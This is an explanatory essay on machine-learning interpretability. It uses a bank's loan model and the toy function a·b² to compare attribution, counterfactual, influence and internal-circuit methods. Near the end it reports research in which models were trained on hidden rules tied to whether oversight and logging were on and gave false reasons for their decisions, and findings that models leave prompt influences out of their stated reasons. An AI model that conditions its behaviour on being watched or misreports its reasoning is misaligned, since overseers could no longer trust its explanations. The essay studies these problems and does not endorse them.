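# Why explainability matters for debugging models and for ethical accountability, and how far interpretability methods can be compared

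## Explaining a model's output, and the two reasons for asking

Interpretability, or explainability, is the degree to which people can find out why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. An explanation is a statement, score or picture offered as the reason for an output. Researchers have never agreed on stricter definitions. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human", but concedes that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that the word covers several distinct ideas, so calling a model interpretable means little without saying in which sense. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) sets a higher standard for "explainability" than for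 "interpretability", but many researchers treat the two words as synonyms.

### How a model comes by its rule

Suppose a bank wants to predict who will repay a loan. It has records of past borrowers, each listing some features of the borrower (income, existing debt, number of late payments, postcode) and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a formula that turns the features into a score using adjustable numbers called parameters. These start at more or less arbitrary values, and the training procedure repeatedly changes them to bring the scores closer to the labels. The bank chooses the kind of formula, the data and the measure of error, but nobody writes the rule that the trained model uses to score borrowers.

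To check the result, engineers set some records aside before training and count how often the model gets them right. They train a model f to make the expected loss E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] small, where X is the features, Y the label and ℓ the penalty for a wrong prediction. The held-out records give an estimate of this loss, and the average error should be about the same for future applicants from the same population. But the estimate only measures how accurate the predictions are on average, and a model can reach the same predictions in more than one way.

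Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree about many individual cases. Suppose each model classifies 900 of 1,000 held-out applicants correctly. If their mistakes fall on different people, the models disagree about 200 applicants.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of models on the same data with the same design, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting point. The models did equally well on held-out data, but their results differed on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe one behaviour. This happened in every application the team tried, from medical imaging to predictions from health records. The training data did not contain enough information to single out one rule for the models to learn.

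D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a different problem, in which the data favour the wrong rule. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they already judged cancerous, so the ink predicted the label. When the model was used to help make the diagnosis, the ink might not be there. A pattern like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in real use, is called a spurious correlation. Testing on more held-out images with ink would only have made the model look better. Testing on data from elsewhere helps, but *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a model can also do well on unfamiliar data by accident and still fail unexpectedly later.

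Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, point out that as long as a model makes errors, another model can distribute them differently, so disagreement between models is not a sign of careless development. Someone among the 200 disputed applicants may still feel that the bank decided at random. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" from Black, Raghavan and a co-author to describe this problem, in which an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

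### Two people who want to know why

The bank now uses its model and turns an applicant down. The engineer who maintains the model has noticed that it rejects too many people who would have repaid. She wants to know what is wrong with it and where to repair it. The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified and what he can do about it.

In general form, these are the two main reasons that Rudin (2018) gives for wanting an explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*: troubleshooting and high-stakes decisions. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, list debugging, accountability and ethics separately and add other reasons, including scientific discovery. Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the sorting of postal codes as an example, and say that explanation is unnecessary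 where mistakes have no serious consequences or where long use has shown that the system works. They argue that the need arises when the problem statement is incomplete. A bank, for example, cannot list every way its model might fail or fully encode what it means by a fair decision. Lipton similarly argues that people ask for an interpretation when the test score leaves out something they care about.

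The engineer needs to know the mechanism that actually produced the output, because she will use the answer to repair the parameters, the training data or the code around them. If the postcode lowers the score but the explanation lists debt as the cause, she will spend the week cleaning the debt records. She can accept a long, messy answer as long as it is correct. She can also check it in a way the applicant can't, by making the change and seeing whether the fault goes away.

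A complete account of the arithmetic would not satisfy the applicant, because he is at least partly asking what Gilpin and colleagues, borrowing from philosophy, call a "why-should" question rather than a "why" question. The arithmetic can show that his postcode lowered his score, but not whether a bank may hold a postcode against anyone. Whether the bank owes him a reason at all is a separate moral and legal question. Lipton says that an explanation meant to support a challenge must rest on claims that could turn out false, and that there must be a way to contest those claims and get the decision changed if they are false. "You made three late payments last year" passes because the applicant can check it against his statements, whereas "Your profile does not meet our criteria" gives him nothing to check.

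The usual proposal for showing someone what he can do about a decision is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Rudin gives the example of a refused borrower who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. She doubts that this is enough, because the smallest change may differ from person to person and the calculation ignores circumstances outside the database. Accurate advice can also work against the lender. Lipton notes that a borrower can improve his debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending the same amount as before, which makes him no more likely to repay.

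The two needs differ most clearly when nothing is wrong with the model. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts were using when Rudin wrote, takes more than 130 inputs, many of them entered by hand. Rudin calculates that if one entry in a hundred contains a typing error, more than half of all forms contain at least one. (With independent errors the figure is 1 − 0.99^130, about 73%.) An engineer could study the formula and find nothing to repair. A defendant with a wrong entry still has a grievance, and to discover the error he needs to see the values that were entered, because the formula would not reveal it.

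### Faithful and convincing

Both questioners need the explanation to be true of the model. An applicant who refutes a reason that played no part in the decision has not challenged its actual basis. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and criticize researchers for often conflating the two.

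To argue for keeping them apart, Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system that highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to its answer. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the content words more convincing, trust the answers that come with them, and perform better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. So a gain in users' performance, though useful, does not establish faithfulness, and neither does their approval. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

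An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Rudin describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second, simpler model could reproduce most of its predictions using race, and someone might then offer "because they are black" as the explanation, even though the first model doesn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a simple model, with race as an input, to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS could still be unfair, since a score can burden one group heavily without using race as an input. But an engineer who relied on ProPublica's explanation to find the cause would have searched for a race variable that may not exist.

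A convincing but false explanation probably harms the applicant more than the engineer, who will eventually see a repair based on it fail. The applicant may accept the decision, or spend a year paying off a debt that had no effect on it. Jacovi and Goldberg say that when a judge relies on a risk score, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. People also give such explanations for their own decisions. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that officials attributed to "leadership" or "originality", but that journalists and social scientists found to disguise racial or gender discrimination. Gilpin and colleagues consider it "fundamentally unethical" to offer a simplified description to increase trust if users cannot understand its limits. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue,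 which it attributes to the explainer's aims.

An explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to a model because, as Rudin says, an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Rudin goes further, arguing that if an explanation is wrong for one decision in ten, nobody can trust it for the decision at hand, and that when the stakes are high the lender should use a model that needs no separate explanation.

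### Kinds of explanation, kinds of access

Such a model is inherently interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow its rule directly. Rudin gives an example that predicts re-arrest using three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences, and reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The bank's version might be a short scorecard. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and Lipton reports that the company cites interpretability as a reason.

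A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is computed for a model that was not built to be readable. Post-hoc methods fall into several families based on different principles. Lipton frames the contrast as asking how the model works versus asking "what else can the model tell me?"

Claims that a model is "inherently interpretable" deserve some suspicion. Lipton observes that a rule list can grow so long that a compact neural network would be easier to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers once considered attention, a mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, inherently interpretable, until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness. They want developers to verify such claims like any others.

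Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the whole model. Doshi-Velez and Kim illustrate the local kind with a rejected loan application. They suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision and global ones to detect bias. An applicant or an engineer may need either kind. Engineers often start from one strange output, and an applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the model treats people like him in general, which his own case cannot show. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) stresses that a local approximation is accurate only for a "slice" of the model, so it is not safe to treat a local explanation as a global one.

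Investigators also differ in what they can access. The bank's engineer can usually inspect everything, while the applicant typically has only his own input and output. A black-box tool uses only inputs and outputs. For example, the engineer might blank out the debt field and watch the score. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's internals, such as its parameters or its activations, the numbers that a neural network computes on the way to an output. People also call the model itself a black box, and Rudin separates two senses of that phrase: a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, judging by its documentation, is a black box only in the second sense.

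All of this is harder for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Unlike the loan model, which has a handful of named inputs and one score, a language model takes in and produces free text, and its internal quantities have no names. Scale was already a problem in 2018, when Gilpin and colleagues noted that a popular image classifier with some 50 million parameters carried out about ten billion operations for a single picture. Language models now have billions of parameters. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), current methods give only partial explanations, and the processes they explain are simpler than the abilities people most want to understand. A language model can write out a reason for its own answer, but that text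 is another output, and it may be fluent without being faithful to how the model produced the answer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that more plausible written explanations tended to be more faithful, but the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility. Such a tendency is also little help in deciding whether a particular explanation is faithful.

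Suppose, finally, that the bank's engineer runs two post-hoc methods on the same refused application. One puts most of the weight on debt, the other on the postcode. Debt seems the more sensible answer because the model ought to be using it, but she is trying to find out whether it does. The accuracy score is the same either way, so it doesn't help her choose between the two explanations. Access to the model's internals doesn't settle the question by itself either. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes using interpretability to verify that a dangerous mechanism is absent as a largely unsolved problem, even for models that anyone may download. She still needs a way to decide which method to believe.

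## How the main families of methods define an explanation

The engineer's two methods may disagree simply because they measure different things. This is easiest to see on a model so small that nobody has to guess how it works:

f(a, b) = a · b²

At a = b = 1 the output is 1. The model is inherently interpretable, since anyone who can multiply can follow it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning* how designers get something comparable for a real task. They restrict the search to readable kinds of model and then minimise

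average loss + C · interpretability penalty

The penalty might be the number of branches in a decision tree, and C sets how much accuracy the designers would give up for a smaller tree.

Even when we know the whole rule, there is no single answer to how much of the output of 1 comes from a and how much from b, because neither factor produces anything without the other. Different methods give (1, 2), (1, 1), (1/2, 1/2) and (1/3, 2/3), listing a first, and all four correctly describe the model. Most of these methods compare the input with a reference input that represents the features being absent. The obvious choice here is (0, 0), where the output is 0.

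### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount while the others stay fixed. For a the slope is ∂f/∂a = b² = 1, and for b it is ∂f/∂b = 2ab = 2, so the gradient is (1, 2). Raising b by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02, twice the effect of the same change in a. The calculation uses no reference input. In a neural network, software computes every slope in one backward pass, so this kind of attribution takes the least compute, but it requires white-box access.

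Words can't be changed by a small amount, so for a language model engineers compute gradients with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in the network. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields. They compute the gradient of the "yes" score minus the "no" score and convert it into one number per field.

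The two slopes in the example add up to 3, while the output is 1. This matters only if someone reads a slope as a share of the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how wrong that reading can be, using a model with one feature, x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

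Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to collect slopes all the way from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. The computer moves along the straight line between the two, takes the gradient at each point, averages, and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Each point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has the form (α, α). The slope there is α² for a and 2α · α = 2α² for b. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives 1/3 for a and 2/3 for b. These add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, as Integrated Gradients always do. In practice, a sum replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient calls, but for this function ten evenly spaced midpoints give 0.3325 and 0.665.

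The method rests on two assumptions. One is that the reference input represents absence. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture, on which the model's score is near zero. But Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that black can be part of the pattern the model detects. Because the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel gets no credit against a black reference, however much the output depends on it.

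The other assumption is that the path is a straight line. If a rises from 0 to 1 before b does, the output stays at 0 while a rises and then goes to 1 as b rises, so the attribution is (0, 1). Raising b first gives (1, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

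### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion needs no slopes. The engineer sets one feature to its reference value, leaves the rest alone, and records how far the output drops:

- for a: f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 0 = 1
- for b: f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1

Occlusion gives (1, 1), which adds up to 2 because removing either factor reduces the whole product to 0. Anyone who can query the model can run this test. Because it removes one feature at a time, it can miss features that substitute for each other. If the model computed the larger of a and b instead, removing either one would leave the output at 1, and occlusion would give (0, 0).

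Shapley values deal with this by trying every combination. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and let n be the number of features. Feature i then gets

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The bracket holds what i adds to S, and the fraction in front is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. In the example v is 0 for no features, 0 for a alone, 0 for b alone and 1 for both. If a arrives first it adds 0 and b then adds 1. If b arrives first it adds 0 and a adds 1. Each feature averages 1/2.

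These two orders are the two cornered paths described earlier, which gave (0, 1) and (1, 0). Shapley averages those results, whereas Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, so its result reflects that b is squared. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems fair.

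If we change the reference to (1, 0), feature a has the same value in the input and the reference, so it adds nothing in either order, and b adds f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 in both. Shapley, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give (0, 1). Only the reference has changed, not the model or the input. The explanation for the refused applicant could change in the same way. His debt may explain most of the refusal if the bank compares him with an average customer, but it will explain none of it if the bank compares him with an approved customer who has the same debt.

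*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known Shapley method. SHAP defines v(S) as the expected output when only the features in S are known, rather than using a single reference input to make the other features absent. Because this expectation is hard to compute, the paper allows two simplifying assumptions. Treating the features as independent allows missing values to be drawn from the whole dataset, and treating the model as linear allows them to be replaced with averages.

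Treating the inputs as independent can change the credit each one gets. Suppose the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and a second model computes b² and never uses a. Its average output is 1/2. In these data, a = 1 implies b = 1, so learning that a = 1 raises the expected output to 1. Thus a adds 1/2 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, and its credit is the average, 1/4. If the analyst instead fills in b from the data without regard to a, knowing a never changes the expected output, so a gets 0.

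Sarpong and Commey report that some researchers reject the first version, which uses a conditional expectation, because it confuses association with cause. Others reject the filled-in version because it queries the model on inputs that never occur, such as (1, 0) here. The filled-in version looks better for the engineer, since she can't repair a model by correcting a feature it doesn't use. Someone studying which facts about a person carry information about the decision might want the conditional version.

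Exact Shapley values are also slow to compute because they require v for all 2ⁿ combinations of features. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most programs estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

### Local surrogates

A different approach is to fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input and read the explanation off the simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME, the standard version, in *Why Should I Trust You?* It looks for

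argmin over g of L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where g is a candidate surrogate, L is its error in imitating f, π gives more weight to points near the input, and Ω penalises complexity.

If "near" means very small numerical changes, the slopes of the fitted plane nearly match the gradient. For a · b², a plane fitted over the square in which both features run from 0.9 to 1.1 has slopes of 1.003 and 2. Over the square from 0 to 2, the slopes are 1.33 and 2.

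As published, LIME divides the input into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and switches them on and off. It draws random subsets of the components and queries the model on each. It then weights each result by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original input and σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and fits a weighted sum with at most K terms. Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees from 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop, but an image network took about ten minutes.

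The example has four on-off combinations, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four count equally, the best-fitting coefficients are (1/2, 1/2), the same as Shapley. If a combination with one feature off has weight w and the one with both off has weight w², as the formula gives for ordinary distance, each feature's coefficient is 1/(1 + w). With w = 1/2, the coefficients are (2/3, 2/3). As the neighbourhood shrinks and w approaches 0, they approach (1, 1), the result of occlusion. LIME's coefficients therefore depend on σ, which the model does not determine.

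Lundberg and Lee noticed that one set of weights makes the regression return exact Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP uses those weights. With two features, it forces the surrogate to match the model at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and weights the other two combinations equally, which gives (1/2, 1/2).

Every local surrogate relies on the assumption that a simple model can approximate the complicated one near the input, and Ribeiro and colleagues admit that this can fail. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it. The surrogate's components may also be unable to represent what the model responds to. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to colour across the whole picture, which a list of patches cannot express.

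### Five choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey trace results like these to five choices that are built into every feature attribution in some form, often without being disclosed to the user. Four of them appear in the example. The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent, and SHAP's two versions define it differently. The reference is what the input is compared with, and changing it turned (1/2, 1/2) into (0, 1). The path is the route between the reference and the input, which is diagonal for Integrated Gradients. The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs count and how much, and in LIME it is controlled by σ.

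The fifth choice, the conservation rule, belongs to methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. These methods start with the output, or its difference from a reference output, and distribute it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. The rule determines how to divide it at each step. Suppose a toy rule splits the credit at every multiplication equally between the two factors. If the network squares b in one step and then multiplies by a, each input gets half the credit. If it multiplies a by b and then by b again, a gets 1/4 and b gets 3/4, even though the function is the same. Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP and DeepLIFT because their results can depend on how the network computes a function, although Sarpong and Commey say that the standard rules avoid the problem on some architectures.

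Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. One of the engineer's lists has debt at the top and the other has the postcode, so this conclusion suggests first checking whether the two programs made the same choices. If one compared the applicant with an all-zero record and the other with the average customer, both lists may be correct, and she has to decide which comparison she meant. If the choices match, at least one list is wrong, perhaps because of a shortcut or too few samples.

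### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, such as the $1,000 less debt that would have got a refused borrower his loan, gives no shares at all. To find one, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, hold the model fixed and search for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the original input. The computer raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Starting from different random points can produce several answers, which Wachter and colleagues regard as an advantage because the smallest change may not be the most useful.

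Suppose we want to lower the output of a · b² from 1 to 0.5. Changing only b means lowering it to √0.5, or about 0.71. Changing only a means lowering it to 0.5. Changing b is the closer option because b moves by about 0.29, while a moves by 0.5.

But "closer" depends on d. If d adds up squared changes, the closest solution changes both features, to about a = 0.89 and b = 0.75. Wachter and colleagues prefer to add up absolute changes, because this tends to leave most features unchanged, and they divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. If a typically varies twice as much as b, its change of 0.5 counts as 0.25, and changing a becomes the closer option.

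On real data, a poor choice of distance can give nonsensical results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-test score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With plain squared distance, the search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With scaled absolute distance, it changed the test score but not the grade average. For the Black students, it also changed their race to white. Students can't act on a change of race, but it is evidence that the model's output depends on race, which they could use to contest a decision.

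The method treats each feature as if it could change without the others. But a borrower whose income rises sharply has probably changed jobs too, and the new job may count against him in the model. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification partly by arguing that one purpose of these explanations is to help people find errors in their records. An error in one entry can leave the others unaffected, as with the mistyped COMPAS forms.

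For language models, a counterfactual explanation changes the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short program function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to neutral letters, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the counterfactual describes a change in how often a behavior occurs.

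### Influence of training examples

None of the methods so far explains where the model's rule came from. The engineer may want to know which past borrowers caused it to score this applicant as it did. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, turn this into a question with a definite answer by asking how the output would change if one record had not been in the training data.

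Let the model be θ · a · b², with θ learned from four records that all have a = b = 1 and have labels 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6. Minimising the squared error sets θ to the average label, which is 1, so the trained model is a · b². Retraining without the record labelled 1.6 lowers θ to 0.8, so the output at (1, 1) falls by 0.2.

Retraining a large model once for every record would take far too long. Influence functions estimate the result from the trained model instead. For a record z, giving it slightly more weight in training moves the parameters at the rate

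−H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the slope of the record's loss and H, the Hessian, is the curvature of the average loss. In the example the loss is ½(1.6 − θ)², its slope at θ = 1 is −0.6, and H is 1, so the rate is 0.6. Removing one of n records takes away a weight of 1/n, here 1/4, and the estimated change is −0.15. The true change was −0.2. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, and with four records a removal is not a small step. In this model the estimate is always (n − 1)/n of the truth, so with 1,000 records it would be off by a tenth of one per cent.

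*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines an example's influence as positive if removing the example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and negative if removing it would raise that confidence. If a higher output means more confidence, the record labelled 1.6 has positive influence and each record labelled 0.8 has negative influence. Koh and Liang also estimate what would happen if a record had been slightly different, which is useful to an engineer who suspects that an entry is wrong.

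The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions. Koh and Liang argue that the estimates are still useful, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched the effect of actually changing the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) briefly surveys other methods, which follow the model through training or retrain it on many random subsets of the data. Most of these methods need the training data as well as the model, so the applicant can't use them.

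### Concepts, probes and circuits inside the network

To apply the remaining white-box tools to the example, suppose a network computes a · b² in two layers. The first layer passes a along and computes h = b² and k = b. The second layer outputs a · h, and nothing uses k. At the input (1, 1) the activations a, h and k are all 1.

A probe is a small model, usually a linear one, that predicts some property of the input from the activations. The engineer records the activations for inputs whose property she knows, fits the probe and tests it on new inputs. Here a probe for b would succeed perfectly because k is a copy of b, even if the output did not depend on b. A probe can therefore show that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. The logit lens, a related tool for language models, needs no training. It applies the model's last step, which turns activations into scores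 for words, to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

Concept methods also test whether the model uses a concept. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). An engineer gathers inputs that show a concept, such as pictures with stripes, and others that don't. She fits a linear classifier to separate the model's activations on the two sets and takes the direction that points towards the concept. She measures the slope of the model's output along that direction for many inputs and reports how often it is positive.

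For the concept "high b", the direction might raise h and k together, and then the slope is positive whenever a is positive. But a classifier that used only k would separate the examples equally well, and the slope along its direction is 0. So the method assumes that the network uses the direction it finds, and that the chosen examples differ only in the concept.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses an activation by changing it. The engineer runs the network on two inputs, copies one activation from the second run into the first, and watches the output. If the first input is (1, 1) and the second is (1, 0), copying h, which is 0 in the second run, turns the output from 1 to 0. Copying k changes nothing, so patching shows that the output depends on h and not on k, which the probe could not show. If the second input is (0, 0), copying either a or h alone turns the output to 0,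 and the result is (1, 1) again. Patching is occlusion applied inside the network, with the second input as the reference, and it has the same problem with backups. It also puts the network into a mixed state that real inputs may never produce.

The activations of a real network rarely have such clear meanings. Suppose the network stored a and h as p = a + h and q = a − h. At the input (1, 1), p is 2 and q is 0, and neither corresponds to anything with a name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to undo this mixing. It turns the activations into a long list of feature values and rebuilds the activations from that list. Its training penalises both the rebuilding error and the use of many features at once. If a and h are seldom active together, the list with the lowest penalty has one feature for each. If they are always active together, the penalty does not particularly favour separating them.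 A person or a language model then names each feature after looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the label is a further guess.

Circuit tracing links such features into a diagram of the computation. Zhong and colleagues use a version that makes the steps readable by replacing parts of the network with transcoders, which imitate those parts using sparse features. The program estimates how strongly each active feature influences each later one and drops the weak links. For the example, the diagram would show b leading to h, and both h and a leading to the output, but would omit k. Near (1, 1), the link from b to h has strength 2 and the link from h to the output has strength 1. Their product, 2, is the slope of b in the gradient. The diagram describes the original network only as far as the transcoders work the same way as the components they replace.

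### Explanations in words

Lists of features and diagrams take expertise to read, and researchers have begun to train language models to read them. Karvonen and colleagues describe two kinds. An activation oracle takes activations and a question in ordinary language, and outputs an answer. A natural-language autoencoder takes an activation and outputs a free description of it. Given the activations of the small network and the question "Is b high?", a good oracle would output "yes". Like a probe, it could get this from k. Both tools only read the activations, so the reader has to infer any cause. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for explicit causal statements, and it found them for only 0.6% of the prompt edits that had changed the behaviour. The wording may also come from what such descriptions usually contain rather than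 from the activation being described.

The easiest way to get an explanation in words is to ask the model for one, or to supply the beginning of the reason and let the model finish it. Zhong and colleagues write the model's "yes" or "no" into its response, add the word "because", and let it continue for ten tokens (word fragments). To show that such a reason can be unfaithful, they train two models to follow hidden rules. One such rule bases an AI system's decision on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. They train one model to give the true fields as its reason and the other to name three unrelated fields, including the user's authorisation. Nobody could tell from a single response which model gives the true reason.

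Models also leave influences out of their explanations without being trained to mislead. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) studied cases in which a suggestion in the prompt had influenced a model's answer. In 59% of the training examples of this kind, the model's closing statement about what it had relied on was "none".

A stated reason can also be too vague to be wrong. If a language model that computes a · b² outputs the explanation "because b is high", that explanation is consistent with the gradient, Shapley values and the counterfactual. A more specific explanation, such as "the output would halve if b fell to 0.71", could be false, and anyone with access to the model can test it.

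### What each family delivers

The methods produce scores, altered inputs, training records, diagrams or sentences. We cannot calculate whether (1/2, 1/2) is closer to the truth than "b leads to h" or than the borrower record labelled 1.6. Even two lists of scores can be in different units, since the 2 in the gradient is a rate of change and the 1/2 in the Shapley result is a share of the output. To compare different types of explanation, we first have to turn each one into the same kind of claim. Karvonen and colleagues do this by asking whether an explanation helps to predict what happens when the prompt changes, which favours methods that are relevant to that question.

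| Family | Question | Output type | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change with each feature, right here? | Slopes: (1, 2) | Internals, for derivatives | Tiny changes are the ones that matter |
| Integrated Gradients | How does the change from the reference divide up along a path? | Shares: (1/3, 2/3) | Internals, for derivatives | The reference means "absent"; the straight line is the right path |
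| Occlusion | How far does the output drop without this feature? | Drops: (1, 1) | Queries | Removing one thing at a time is enough |
| Shapley values | What does the feature add on average, over all orders? | Shares: (1/2, 1/2) | Queries; often background data | The chosen meaning of "absent" |
| Relevance propagation | How does the output divide up on the way back through the layers? | Shares | Internals | The conservation rule |
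| Local surrogate | Which simple model imitates this one nearby? | Weights | Queries | A simple model fits; the neighbourhood is the right size |
| Counterfactual | What change would give a different output? | Altered input: b = 0.71 or a = 0.5 | Queries; derivatives speed up the search | The distance measure; features can change separately |
| Training-example influence | Which training records moved this output? | Ranked records | Training data; usually internals | For influence functions, a smooth loss at its single lowest point |
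| Concept method | Does the output rise in the direction of this concept? | Score per concept | Internals; examples of the concept | The direction found is one the network uses |
| Probe | Can this property be read from the activations? | Accuracy of the probe | Internals; labelled inputs | None about use, which it does not test |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which few features make up this activation? | Active features with labels | Internals; many activations | Meanings are sparse, and the labels fit |
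| Activation patching | Does swapping this activation change the output? | Change in output | Internals, with the power to alter them | The second input is a fair comparison; mixed states behave normally |
| Circuit tracing | By what steps does the input lead to the output? | Diagram | Internals; substitute components | The substitutes work like the originals |
| Trained reader | What does this activation contain? | Sentences | Internals; a trained reader | The words come from the activation |
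| Stated reasons | What reason does the model give? | Sentences | Queries | The text reflects the computation |

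## Finding faults in models: the argument and the case reports

The engineer wants an explanation because she has a model to repair. Surveys usually justify this in a sentence or two. Allen and colleagues ask how anyone could diagnose a problem in a system without understanding the model and how it interacts with the data. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list things that can go wrong, such as biased or scarce training data, and recommend explanations for debugging them. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

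1. Many rules fit the training data and the held-out data equally well, so a good score does not reveal which rule the model follows.
2. A failed test shows that the rule is wrong for some inputs, but not what is wrong with it.
3. A repair has to change whatever causes the errors.
4. The engineer therefore needs an explanation of the errors before she can repair the model.

The bank's model may be rejecting good borrowers because it penalises a postcode, because a programmer entered missing incomes as zero, or because the records include too few borrowers like them. Each cause needs a different repair, but the bank can't tell from the number of wrongful rejections which one is responsible.

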